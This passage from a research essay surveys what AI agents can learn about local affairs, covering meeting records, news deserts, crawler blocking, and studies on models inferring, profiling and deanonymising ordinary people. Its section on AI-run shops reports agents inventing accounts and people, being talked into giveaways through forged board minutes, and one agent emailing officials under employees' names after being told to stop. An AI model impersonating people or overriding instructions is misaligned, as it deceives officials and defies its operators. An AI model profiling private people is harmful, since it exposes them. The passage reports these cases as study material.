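In 2021, New York law required towns with a regularly updated website to post meeting documents before the meeting, as far as practicable. For *Planning Boards Across New York State Are Violating the Open Meetings Law* (2021), the New York Coalition For Open Government checked 20 town planning boards, mostly on their meetings that March. Five had posted the documents, ten had posted only an agenda, three had posted no agenda since 2020, and two, in Leroy and Pomfret, had posted nothing about their meetings.

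Smaller towns did worse. Half of the ten towns with at least 29,000 people passed, while all ten smaller towns failed, including Leroy, which has 7,000 people, the same as the town in the example. But the largest town in the sample, Islip, with 333,000 people, also failed.

The law later set a firm deadline of 24 hours before the meeting, but compliance remained poor. When the coalition checked 18 towns in autumn 2022, 72 per cent failed, according to the Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Harrietstown reprimanded for not uploading meeting docs* (2022). Harrietstown had posted its agendas and minutes but not the documents.

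Both samples are small, the first check took place during the pandemic, and the coalition campaigns for more openness. The checks also looked for documents rather than minutes, so they may understate how much an agent could learn about past votes. Anyone can ask the town for copies of the missing documents, sometimes for a fee. An agent could write the request but would have to wait for a clerk to answer. The share of records online is presumably even lower where there is no disclosure law or where local offices have no website.

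### Meetings with no reporter

A local reporter can write down some of what the minutes omit, such as who objected and which member seemed to be wavering. In many places nobody does this any more. *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026), from the Local News Initiative at Northwestern University's Medill School, reports that 238 US counties now have no local news source, 26 more than a year earlier. That is about 8 per cent of all counties. Between July 2025 and August 2026, 170 newspapers closed.

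The closures left a 130-mile, five-county stretch of southern Illinois with almost no local journalism. The regional daily has three news reporters for an area as large as Massachusetts and New Jersey combined. New outlets have replaced only some of the losses. Medill's researchers identified 287 local news start-ups between 2022 and 2026, according to the Local News Initiative's *Inside the 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026).

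The number of counties with no news source understates how many planning boards go uncovered. In 2025 another 1,524 counties had just one source, according to PRSA's *As Newspapers Close, News Deserts Expand, Report Finds* (2025), and a single weekly paper is unlikely to send someone to every town's planning meetings. Rebuild Local News' *New Local Journalist Index Reveals 2026 Data on Local News Crisis*, which counts journalists instead of outlets, classes 70 per cent of counties as severely undercovered.

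Better search can't make up for the loss of local reporting, because there is no article to find. The loss will affect what agents can learn about the late 2020s more than what they can learn about earlier years, when more reporters were working.

### Pages that disappear

An agent predicting how the board will treat the flats might need the board's decisions from ten years ago, which may no longer be online. Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024) tested nearly a million web pages that Common Crawl, a public archive of web text, had collected between 2013 and 2023. By October 2023, 25 per cent of the pages no longer worked: 16 per cent had disappeared from sites that still worked, and for the other 9 per cent the whole site had gone. The loss was 38 per cent for pages from 2013 and about 20 per cent for those from 2021.

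Pew also followed links on government websites. Only 6 per cent were dead, but city government pages had the highest rate.

A document at a dead address may still exist elsewhere, for example if a town moved its minutes to a new part of its site. However, Pew could test only pages that Common Crawl had found, which probably excludes many obscure ones.

Archived copies reduce the loss of web pages. The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* checked Pew's full set of 5.4 million addresses against the Wayback Machine, its public collection of old web pages. About 26 per cent of the addresses were dead, but the Archive had copies for 16 per cent of the total, leaving 10 per cent with neither a live page nor a copy. For ordinary pages from 2013, the copies cut the loss from 38 to about 23 per cent. The results for recent years overstate the Archive's coverage, because it has imported recent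 data from Common Crawl, the source of Pew's sample. A further 18 per cent of the addresses still worked but had no copy, so those pages could still be lost permanently.

Local newspapers are now making such copies harder to collect. Nieman Lab's *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access* (2026) counted 382 news sites that barred at least one of the Archive's crawlers in May 2026, of which 342 were local. The January count was 241, though some of the rise may be due to more thorough checking. USA Today Co. owned about 80 per cent of the January sites, or roughly 190. According to Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026), major publishers began blocking the Archive because they feared that AI companies would take their articles from it. If one of these papers later closes and takes down its site, its coverage of the planning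 board may be lost.

### Sites that refuse AI crawlers

A crawler is a program that visits web pages and collects their text. Site owners can list which crawlers they allow in a robots.txt file, but this works only if the crawler's operator respects it. AI companies run different crawlers for different purposes. If a newspaper blocks the one that gathers training text, its articles may stay out of future models' weights, but an agent could still find them through search. Blocking search crawlers, or those that open a page at a user's request, can directly limit what the agent finds or reads.

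In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) audited 14,000 websites that had supplied text to three large public training collections. Between April 2023 and April 2024, the share of all text from sites that fully barred at least one AI organisation's crawler rose from about 1 per cent to between 5 and 7 per cent. The share rose from under 3 per cent to between 20 and 33 per cent for text from the largest sites, and from 3 to nearly 45 per cent for text from large news sites.

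Later counts distinguish more clearly between crawlers. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) covers the million most visited websites and a separate list of 3,668 news outlets. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026) covers the 10,000 most popular sites in late November 2026, and *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) covers start-ups. The training column is for OpenAI's GPTBot.

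| Sites | Source | Block the training crawler, % | Block a search or user-request crawler, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top thousand | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | 25.2 | – |
| Top million | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | 10.6 | 6.5 |
| News outlets | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | 34.2 | – |
| 6,368 of the top 10,000 | AnswerIndex | 16.8 | 6.7 |
| 569 start-ups | *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* | – | 0.5 |

AnswerIndex's figures may be too low because it excluded 715 sites that refused its request for the robots.txt file. If all of those sites also block AI crawlers, the figures would be 25.2 per cent for training and 16.2 per cent for search.

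Blocking is more common among popular sites than obscure ones, which counts against the sceptical argument. Owners of little-known sites often haven't considered blocking. Among the start-ups, 82 per cent did not mention any AI crawler in their files. Small-town websites may be similar, although a start-up has more reason than a town to want AI systems to find it.

Newspapers matter more than most sites for local knowledge, but they are also more likely to block AI crawlers, and the more careful newspapers block them most often. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 55.4 per cent of outlets with a high rating for factual reporting barred GPTBot, against 3.7 per cent of those with a low rating. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) likewise found fewer rules against AI crawlers on misinformation sites than on reputable news sites. If sites block search crawlers in the same pattern, an agent might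 find an angry blog post about new flats but miss the newspaper's account of the planning hearing.

Some publishers now refuse all crawlers except those on an approved list. Dow Jones, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, adopted this policy in May 2026, according to *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck and Tameez, 2026). Only about 2 per cent of 1,000 leading English-language publishers had such a policy. *AI bots ignored our “do not enter” sign* (Nakashima, 2026) describes how Bay City News, a local outlet in the San Francisco Bay Area, started blocking AI bots that had disregarded its stated rules.

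Paywalls also keep out human readers. Fewer than one in five Americans pays for news, so most of the town's residents could not read a subscribers-only report on the flats.

### Groups that outsiders cannot count

Closed groups are the hardest barrier to measure, because outsiders cannot see how many there are or what their members discuss. They probably matter more in countries such as Brazil and India, where people commonly share local news on WhatsApp. A village there may have no newspaper or council website but have a group chat where residents discuss local matters every day, such as who is getting the new road. A web search would find almost nothing about such a village.

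The same facts would be unrecorded in one place and recorded only privately in another. This weakens step 2 of the sceptical argument, which claims that people seldom or never write about local arrangements. People may write about them more than ever, but in messages that search engines and model developers have no right to read.

Public posts can also disappear from public view. Pew followed nearly 5 million tweets from spring 2023, and within about three months 18 per cent were no longer publicly visible. Most had disappeared because the whole account had been made private, suspended or deleted by its owner. Over 40 per cent of the tweets in Turkish and Arabic were no longer visible, so an agent studying a town in Turkey would lose such evidence faster than one studying a town in Ohio.

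### What software can open

Software can already recover much of what is in recordings. Researchers built LocalView, a database that lets anyone search transcripts of local-government meetings posted on YouTube. An agent could transcribe years of the planning board's hearings overnight and list everyone who spoke about flats, which no resident would have time to do.

A transcript still omits some of what people in the room could see. The Department of State's course advises boards to ask speakers for their names, to clarify who "he" or "they" are, and to describe aloud anything people point to on a plan. If a board ignores this advice, the transcript may record only that "he" objected to the wall "over there". A model that can process the video might work out some of these references. Models cannot transcribe unrecorded meetings, and small towns have less money for cameras.

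Scanned pages and tables pose a similar problem because models can have trouble reading them. Afolabi's team suspected that tables in PDF reports were one reason why models knew so few Nigerian statistics. Models are getting better at reading, though their results on scanned pages are still uneven. Once a town has scanned its old files, each new generation of models is likely to read them more easily.

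Some local records exist only on paper partly because scanning costs money, and a town of 7,000 has little reason to scan variances from the 1980s unless someone asks for them. Companies have done some of this work where it is profitable. Data brokers compile public records such as property deeds and sell access to them, so an agent with a budget could learn who owns the land around the garage without waiting for the clerk.

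Transcription software might also lead board members to say less in meetings. The course advises them not to say anything they wouldn't want to see in print. Members who know that a searchable transcript will appear the next morning have more reason to follow that advice, and may try to persuade each other outside the meeting instead.

### What depends on permission

Better models don't remove the barriers around private groups and paid newspapers, because access depends on people's permission. AI companies can often buy that permission. *The Wall Street Journal*'s list of approved crawlers includes three from OpenAI, which has a licensing deal worth over $250 million with News Corp, the owner of the *Journal*'s publisher, Dow Jones. News Corp's chief executive has said that it will try to persuade AI companies to pay and will sue them if that fails.

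Licensing deals between news publishers and AI companies will probably improve access to national news more than to local knowledge. A small weekly has little to offer an AI company on its own, though a chain that owns hundreds of local papers could license them together. Even then, the licence would cover only what the papers had printed.

Individuals can also give an agent access. If the developer connects an email account, the agent can read years of correspondence with the town, some of which no search engine has indexed. A neighbour could let an agent read the Facebook group, although the other members have not agreed to this. In each case the agent sees only what one person can see. To learn about a whole town, it would need the cooperation of people in many separate groups, including some who oppose the person it works for.

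For the developer's question, an agent could make a good forecast of the vote from the rules, the past votes and the arguments people made in public. These are either online already or behind barriers that are mostly getting weaker, apart from pages with no surviving copy. The retired engineer's influence is not recorded in any of these sources, so better search or transcription would not reveal it. The agent could still learn of it by asking the clerk or a local architect, if one of them were willing to tell it.

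## What models know, infer and find about people who are not famous

The developer's agent could learn about the members of the planning board by recalling facts from its training text, inferring facts from their names or writing, or searching the web. Models recall very little about most ordinary people, but they infer some traits well. For a few dollars, a model with search can find dozens of facts about a person who has left traces online.

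### What models recall

Models memorise some personal details word for word. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, collected 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (which identify devices on the internet) from the Pile, a public training collection. They gave models trained on the Pile up to 80 tokens of the text before each item and checked whether the models reproduced the item exactly. Pythia-6.9b, which has 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 13.6 per cent of the items, including about 20 per cent of the email addresses, 14 per cent of the IP addresses and 4 per cent of the phone numbers. The smallest model, with 160 million parameters, reproduced 2.7 per cent of the items.

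Like the encoding test that Calderon's team used, this test measures what a model has stored, which is more than a stranger could get by asking. Anyone who has the 80 tokens before a phone number has probably seen the page, including the number. The model may also have inferred some of the email addresses rather than stored them, since the text before an address often names the person and the organisation.

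Asking a model about ordinary people by name is a more direct test. Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, let 303 volunteers from 19 EU countries check what GPT-4o associated with their full names. The volunteers chose from 50 attributes and judged the answers themselves. They marked 45 per cent of the model's top answers as correct, but the rate varied widely between attributes:

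| Attribute | Volunteers who checked it | Correct, % | Volunteers who said it was online, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 105 | 94 | 87 |
| Native language | 56 | 77 | 66 |
| Eye colour | 54 | 72 | 33 |
| Place of birth | 39 | 38 | 33 |
| Residence | 24 | 29 | 58 |
| Employer | 7 | 14 | 57 |
| Occupation | 30 | 7 | 83 |
| Date of birth | 44 | 4 | 49 |
| Phone number | 4 | 0 | 50 |

The highest scores aren't evidence that GPT-4o knew anything about these people, because a name usually indicates a person's gender and often their native language. Accuracy was 50 per cent for volunteers who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background, and 28 per cent for those who thought it did not. Answers were slightly less accurate for people with rare names than for people with common ones. If the model had been recalling facts about individuals, a rare name should have helped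 it find the right person.

Staufer and Morehouse's tool gave GPT-4o hints about the answers. It asked the model to complete fragments, and these included the first two letters of the volunteer's true answer along with 20 random pairs of letters. A model completing an eye colour that begins with "bl" will probably answer "blue" whoever the person is. Staufer and Morehouse doubt that the model was just guessing the most common trait, because it also did well for people with less common ones, such as blue eyes, but the hints could also explain that result.

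The low scores are more informative. Even with the hints, GPT-4o gave the right occupation for only 2 of 30 people, although 25 of them said their occupation could be found online. The fragments may have confused the model in some cases. GPT-4o is also an old model now, and a current one might do better if asked a plain question.

Newer models can recall some people with a modest public profile. For *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) wrote 822 fictional interviews based on real people who had answered questions about themselves on a Reddit forum and linked to their own web pages. Few of these people are famous, but all had sought an audience, and many were journalists, filmmakers, company founders or professors. The interviews left out names and other direct identifiers, and the models had to name the person described. Without search, three open-weight models from 2026 named the right person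 in 15 to 28 per cent of the interviews, compared with 2.8 per cent for the older GPT-4.1 Mini.

### What models infer

A model can also work out facts about someone it has never encountered. If a person complains online about waiting to make a hook turn on the way to work, they probably live in Melbourne, where drivers at some junctions turn right from the left-hand lane. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues tested this kind of inference on 520 real Reddit profiles that people had labelled with eight personal attributes. According to *SPARC* (2026), a paper on inferring such attributes from speech, Staab's study showed that models could infer personal information without having memorised the text.

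*GraphProfiler* (2026) describes a newer system that also cites the posts behind each guess. It inferred 86.7 per cent of attributes correctly on SynthPAI, a set of comments that language models wrote as invented people. Such comments may contain clearer clues than real ones, but the system also scored 84.6 per cent on PANDORA, a set of real Reddit comments. Removing the posts it had cited reduced its accuracy much more than removing the same number of random posts, so the guesses depended on what each person had written.

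Other inferences use only a name. Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, had models guess the race or ethnicity of people in US voter files. The best model was right 83.8 per cent of the time, compared with 78.0 per cent for a standard method based on census tables of names and neighbourhoods. The same approach worked for religious sects in Lebanon, castes in India and ethnic groups in Uganda, although such tables often don't exist in these countries.

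A correct guess of this kind is not knowledge of the person. Suppose 84 of every 100 people with a certain type of name belong to one group. A model that assigns all 100 to that group is right about 84 of them, but it can't distinguish them from the other 16. Inferences from a person's own posts are closer to knowledge, because the answer depends on what the person wrote.

The difference matters less to someone dealing with large numbers of people. A political party deciding which villages to visit can accept being wrong about one voter in six. But a developer who needs four votes from a board of seven cannot rely on guesses based on the members' ages and neighbourhoods, because even if they are right about five members, they might be wrong about the two who decide the vote.

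### Looking up a named person

Search makes a much larger difference. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that takes a person's name and main affiliation and compiles a profile from public web pages. They tested it on 30 consenting people, picked at random from the first authors at a computer science conference, and checked every fact by hand.

| Method | Facts per person | Correct, % | Time per person |
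|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without search | 3.7 | 0 | 4 seconds |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro without search | 3.3 | 7 | 24 seconds |
| Agent using GPT-4o | 70.3 | 92 | 5 minutes |
| Agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.9 | 93 | 21 minutes |
| Agent using GPT-4.1 | 100.7 | 79 | 14 minutes |
| Human experts | 15.4 | 100 | 18 minutes |

From memory, GPT-4o and Gemini stated almost nothing true about these researchers. The agent used the same models and found dozens of correct facts about each researcher, for less than $3 per person with Gemini. The GPT-4o version refused to profile 30 per cent of the people, while the other two versions in the table refused 3 per cent.

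The human experts found far fewer facts but made no errors. A profile of 96 facts that is 93 per cent correct contains about seven false ones, and the GPT-4.1 profiles contained about 21 false facts each. Anyone who wanted to act on a fact from such a profile would need to check it first.

Academics publish a lot about themselves, so Chen and colleagues also tested the GPT-4.1 version on 30 volunteers of different ages and occupations. It found an average of 68 facts per person in about six minutes, and the volunteers confirmed that 92 per cent were correct. Only 70 per cent of the web addresses it gave as sources were correct. About half of the people in the research were scholars, and the team thinks its results are probably an upper bound.

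Some of the facts were not on any page. From one volunteer's public posts, the agent inferred a weekly commute between two cities, the location of the family home and a rough level of wealth. The volunteer confirmed all of this and was shocked. The volunteer had never written these facts down, so step 2 of the sceptical argument, that people seldom or never write about such things, was true in this case, but the agent could still infer them from other posts.

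### Putting a name to an anonymous account

An agent may have to identify someone from only a description, such as the posts they wrote on a forum. This is called deanonymisation, and researchers did it long before language models. In a well-known case, they matched anonymous film ratings released by Netflix to named IMDb accounts. In a new version of that test, *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that agents identified 79.2 per cent of people when given the fewest ratings, compared with 56.0 per cent for a classical matching method.

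*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could identify people from ordinary text in three settings. In the first, agents searched the web for the real person behind an account or interview. In the second, a system started with a person's LinkedIn profile and looked for their account on Hacker News, a technology forum, among about 89,000 others. In the third, it looked for two sets of Reddit posts by the same person. Recall is the share of people the system correctly matched, and precision is the share of its answers that were right.

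| Test | People | Recall, % | Precision, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users to real names | 338 | 67 | 90 |
| Academics on Reddit to real names | 25 | 52 | 72 |
| Reddit users seeking career advice to real names | 36 | 25 | 90 |
| Scientists in anonymised interviews to real names | 33 | 27 | 82 |
| LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts | 987 | 45 | 99 |
| Film fans across Reddit communities | 9,781 | 3 | 99 |
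| Reddit users before and after a one-year gap | 5,000 | about 33 | 99 |

The web searches cost between $1 and $4 per person. On the LinkedIn test, an adapted version of the Netflix method had a recall of 0.1 per cent at the same precision. Lermen and colleagues point out that a skilled investigator could recognise the same clues, so the main change is in the cost.

Models often combine memory and search to identify people. In Wen and Li's test, the five best systems correctly named 47 to 48 per cent of the people when they could search. In about half of its correct answers, Kimi K3 searched for the name before any page had shown it, so it was checking a name it had recalled. It still got 81 per cent of those cases right when the researchers repeated them without search. The Gemini models relied much more on names they found while searching. The main difficulty for all the systems was getting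 the right person to appear in the search results. When the right person did appear, the systems picked them 91 per cent of the time.

Instructions to protect privacy made the models identify fewer people but did not reliably stop them from searching. When Wen and Li told the models not to identify anyone, average accuracy fell from 75 to 22 per cent on 143 interviews that at least one system had solved. In 37 per cent of the cases where a model then gave no name, its searches had already returned the correct one.

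### Test subjects who are easy to find

Researchers need to know who each person is to score these tests, and they usually know because the person has made it public. People who do that are easier to find than most. For example, the 338 Hacker News users had all linked to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, but these users had probably been less careful about the rest of what they wrote than people who wanted to stay anonymous.

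The identification rate for the interviews with scientists depends heavily on which subjects are counted. Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals, including 125 scientists, with identifying details partly removed. Lermen and colleagues tried to identify only the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, and judged that they had found 9. That is 27 per cent of those they tried to identify, but 7 per cent of all the scientists.

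Wen and Li tried all 1,250 interviews and found 43 convincing matches, or 3.4 per cent. This is lower than the 48 per cent on their fictional interviews partly because of selection, but also because they used a smaller model on the real interviews and counted a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four attempts. Nobody has confirmed the 43 matches. Still, the lower figure is probably a better guide to how many working people such a system could identify from an interview about their job.

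Selection can also make a system's answers look more reliable than they would be in practice. In most of the tests by Lermen and colleagues, everyone had a match to find, whereas most people on LinkedIn have no Hacker News account. The team gives a formula for how this affects precision:

precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F).

Here π is the share of people who have a match. T is the share of those people whom the system matches correctly, and M is the share it matches to the wrong account. F is the share of people without a match whom it matches to an account anyway. Suppose T is 45 per cent and M and F are each 0.5 per cent. Then 99 per cent of the system's answers are right if everyone has a match, but only 47 per cent are right if one person in 100 has one.

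A system can compensate by answering only when it is very confident. Lermen and colleagues estimate that theirs could still find 9 per cent of matches at 90 per cent precision if only one person in 10,000 had a match. That would require it to give a false match for only about one in a million of the people who have none. But they tested only about 5,000 such people, so the estimate must rest on seeing no false matches among them. They might also have seen none if the true rate were as high as 6 in 10,000, and at that rate fewer than 2 per cent of the system's answers would be right.

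### Who is exposed

People who write a lot online are much easier to identify. Among the Reddit film fans, recall at 90 per cent precision was 3 per cent for those who mentioned only one film in both sets of posts and 48 per cent for those who mentioned ten or more. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) reports a similar contrast in conversations with AI systems. With a false-match rate of 10 per cent, an attacker could link at least one anonymous conversation to its author for 50 to 75 per cent of users in a set of programming sessions, but for only about 10 per cent in a set of general chats.

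Fame is a poor guide to how easily a model can identify someone. When Wen and Li counted only confident answers, the systems identified an average of 51 per cent of professors and 6 per cent of actors. A professor's university, subject and publications together usually point to one person, whereas an actor shares each film credit with the rest of the cast.

None of these studies compares countries, but exposure is probably greater where institutions put more records online, such as company registers, property deeds and staff pages, and where people discuss their work on public sites. Chen and colleagues found that many of their facts came from university and academic websites, which the people concerned did not control. An agent would find much less about a trader in a town where officials keep paper files and residents talk in closed groups. Common names also make a search harder, as they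 did in Bojie Li's questions about researchers.

Local officials in a country with good online records are probably easy to profile. A town's website lists a planning-board member's name and position, which is about as much as Chen's agent started with. If the agent performed as well on officials as on academics, profiling 1,000 officials would cost less than $3,000. Human experts working at the speed measured in Chen's test would need about 300 hours and find far fewer facts.

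Brokers and fixers are people whose influence comes from whom they know, such as a trader who finances a local chairman or someone who can get a stalled permit moving. Their role has no official title, and they often have good reason not to write about it. Once someone has named a fixer, an agent can look up that person's companies, property and relatives like anyone else's. Discovering that the person matters is harder, and none of these studies tested whether an agent can do it. They all gave the system either a name or a text by or about the person it had to identify.

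The retired engineer from the planning-board example falls between the two groups. If he gives his name when he speaks at a hearing, an agent can find it in the minutes and might then discover where he worked and which board members he worked with. It could infer that they listen to him. But in a small town, many board members have former colleagues, so this would be a guess from a general pattern until someone who attends the meetings confirmed it.

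For answers from memory, these results support step 3 of the sceptical argument, that models have poor knowledge of what people seldom write about. For anyone with a public record, they are strong evidence against step 4, that models cannot easily make up for this. The sceptics' case is stronger for influence that nobody has recorded, and for decisions where a single error about a person would do serious harm.

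## An AI agent running a shop: learning local facts on the job

An agent can also learn facts that nobody has written down, by asking people who know them or by trying something and recording the result. Some of the best evidence on how well this works comes from small shops. Since 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI systems, have let agents run several. The agents learned many local facts within days or weeks, often because somebody told them. Many of their mistakes involved facts they already had or could easily have looked up.

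### A fridge, a shop and a café

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (June 2025) describes the first trial, in which an agent nicknamed Claudius spent about a month running a small fridge with a self-service checkout in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It could search the web, change prices, talk to customers on the messaging service Slack, and pay Andon Labs' staff by the hour to restock. It also kept notes, because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. The December sequel, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), covers a second phase with newer models, better tools and extra machines in New York and London.

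In April 2026 Andon Labs opened two businesses to the public, a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. According to the news site blooloop, the AI agent in San Francisco chose the products, prices, opening hours and decor, and hired the staff. Fortune (2026) reported that each business has a lead agent that directs other agents handling purchasing, customer messages and logistics. People do the physical work.

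| Business | Agent | Model | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office fridge, first phase | Claudius | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Lost money over about a month |
| Office fridges, second phase | Claudius | Claude Sonnet 4.0, later 4.5 | Few loss-making weeks by the end |
| Andon Market, San Francisco | Luna | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $100,000 at the start, $60,000 in September 2026 |
| Andon Café, Stockholm | Mona | Google's Gemini, later GPT-5.5 | 300,000 kronor in March 2026, 18,486 in June |

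The balances for the two public businesses come from Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which quotes a local reporter, and Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). The café lost 94 per cent of its money in under three months, but The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported in May that much of the spending had been on one-time set-up costs. In November, Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026) reported that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

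### Suppliers and the kitchen

Claudius was good at finding suppliers. When an employee asked for the Dutch chocolate milk Chocomel, it quickly found two sellers of Dutch goods by searching the web. But in the first phase Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler without telling Claudius, so the trial could not test whether an agent learns which suppliers are slow or unreliable.

The agents in the public businesses dealt with real suppliers. Thirteen days after the San Francisco shop opened, Luna wrote *On Running a Real Business*, a post for the shop's blog that mentions vendors who stop replying. An agent can only learn which vendors do this by writing to them and waiting.

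In Stockholm, Mona set up accounts with wholesalers but used them badly. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that by early May, Mona had missed its main wholesaler's deadlines five times and had to place expensive emergency orders with a grocery delivery service. It also placed ten orders with another supplier in 48 hours, which wasted $106 in delivery fees. Mona may have missed the first deadline because it lacked that information, but this can't explain the fifth. Landymore's *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026) quotes Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs on the likely cause of the surplus orders, which is that Mona had no memory of placing an order once it dropped out of the context window.

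Mona made other mistakes because it had probably never received the relevant facts in any form. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. It suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, but the baristas pointed out that they would probably explode. It also arranged a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, when nobody was there to open up and the driver had no key or door code.

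The baristas could correct such mistakes in a message or two, and Mona could have asked them just as easily before ordering. But an agent has to notice that it doesn't know whether the kitchen has a stove before it can ask. Some of the mistaken purchases, such as 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, could have been avoided without any local knowledge.

### What customers will pay

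Claudius learned about demand mainly from requests on Slack and often failed to act on them. One customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind, and passed up a profit of about $85. It raised a price because of high demand only once during the month, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit. It also kept charging $3.00 for Coke Zero after a customer pointed out that the same drink was free in the staff fridge next to the shop.

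The largest loss began when an employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a heavy metal. Others wanted one too. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes would cost, which it could have found with a web search, and sold them for less than it had paid.

Early sales can also be a poor guide to demand. The café took 44,000 kronor, or about $4,659, in its first two weeks. Mona had negotiated two unusual deals. A customer paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. If the total includes both deals, they made up 27 per cent of it. Many of the other customers probably came because an AI ran the café. If Mona had planned later orders from those two weeks, it would have bought far too much for the café's November trade.

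### Whom to believe

Anthropic's employees began testing Claudius's limits as soon as they could talk to it, and persuaded it to hand out discount codes, lower prices it had already quoted, and give away items, including a tungsten cube. One employee questioned the point of a 25 per cent staff discount when about 99 per cent of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end the discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. It had the relevant fact and had drawn the right conclusion, so this was an error of judgement. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful makes them too willing to please customers.

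In the second phase, Claudius got a manager, another agent, and staff voted on its name. One employee claimed, without evidence, that their whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", which a colleague, Mihir, had suggested. Claudius believed this, then confused naming the manager with choosing one and announced that Mihir was the new chief executive. Anthropic's staff had to reverse the decision.

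Anthropic also let reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* try to trick the system. One of them showed Claudius forged board minutes that suspended the manager agent's authority. According to Slashdot, the reporters got the machine to give away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt.

An agent sometimes doesn't need to know whom to trust. In the second phase, Claudius could send customers a payment link and collect the money before ordering anything, so it had less need to know which of them would pay. Forged minutes are harder to deal with, because the agent needs someone reliable to check them with.

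### Permits and laws

The agents handled written rules fairly well when they looked for them. After Andon Labs sent Mona the café's lease, Mona listed the urgent tasks, including food registration, the landlord's approvals and the deadline for a $13,000 deposit. It also applied for an outdoor seating permit through a police website that did not require BankID, Sweden's electronic identification. Its first application included a sketch of the street outside, which Mona had never seen, and the police sent the application back. Mona eventually got the permit.

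Claudius made mistakes about laws that anyone can look up. An employee asked for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The manager agent proposed terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, and Claudius raised no objection. Another employee then told them about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law that bans such contracts. When someone reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius offered that person a job as a guard, though it had no authority to hire anyone and the pay of $10 an hour was below California's minimum wage.

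The models may well have stored both laws during training. If so, these mistakes were recall failures like those Calderon's team measured, though nobody tested this. Either way, looking up the rules before making an offer would have prevented both mistakes.

### Errors that more information would not fix

For a time, Claudius told customers to send payments to a Venmo account that did not exist. It also described a conversation about restocking with Sarah at Andon Labs, where nobody by that name worked. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Such inventions do more harm than gaps in an agent's knowledge, because an agent that treats an invented answer as fact has no reason to ask for the correct one.

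Mona's most serious misconduct, which also had nothing to do with missing facts, was sending emails to the alcohol licensing office under an Andon Labs employee's name. It reasoned that officials would answer a person faster. After being told to stop, it used another colleague's name.

### What changed after the first phase

Claudius became much better at finding goods, setting prices and completing sales, and by the end of the second phase it rarely had a loss-making week. Anthropic had changed the model, the tools and the instructions, and many customers had grown tired of asking for discounts, so the results can't show how much each change contributed.

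Anthropic counts new procedures among the most effective changes. Claudius had to check both price and delivery date with its research tools before quoting either. As a result, it quoted higher prices and longer but more realistic waits. Claudius could also see what it had paid for each item, and a customer database kept track of orders, suppliers and deliveries.

The manager agent helped less. After it arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. It approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. It ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. Its figures were also unreliable. In one message it said the shop still needed $12,287.25 in sales to reach a $15,000 target, but the total it gave in the same message implied $12,350.80.

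Andon Labs replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5 at the café to compare how the two ran the business, which provides a rough test of changing the model alone. Kajetan Grzelczak, a barista, told Nextgov/FCW that Mona had become much more exacting and now checked the stock down to the box. Yet on the day of the interview, there were no cinnamon buns because Mona hadn't ordered any, and most of the menu was unavailable. One barista's impression and one visit are limited evidence, but more careful counting evidently did not guarantee better ordering.

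Keeping records was not enough either, because the agents did not always consult them. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes how Luna wrote an attendance policy for the San Francisco shop, then failed to apply it to a worker who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. For months it gave warnings and arranged extra training. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Requiring Luna to search its records before any decision about staff might have prevented the delay, much as compulsory checks improved Claudius's prices.

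### Small stakes and willing helpers

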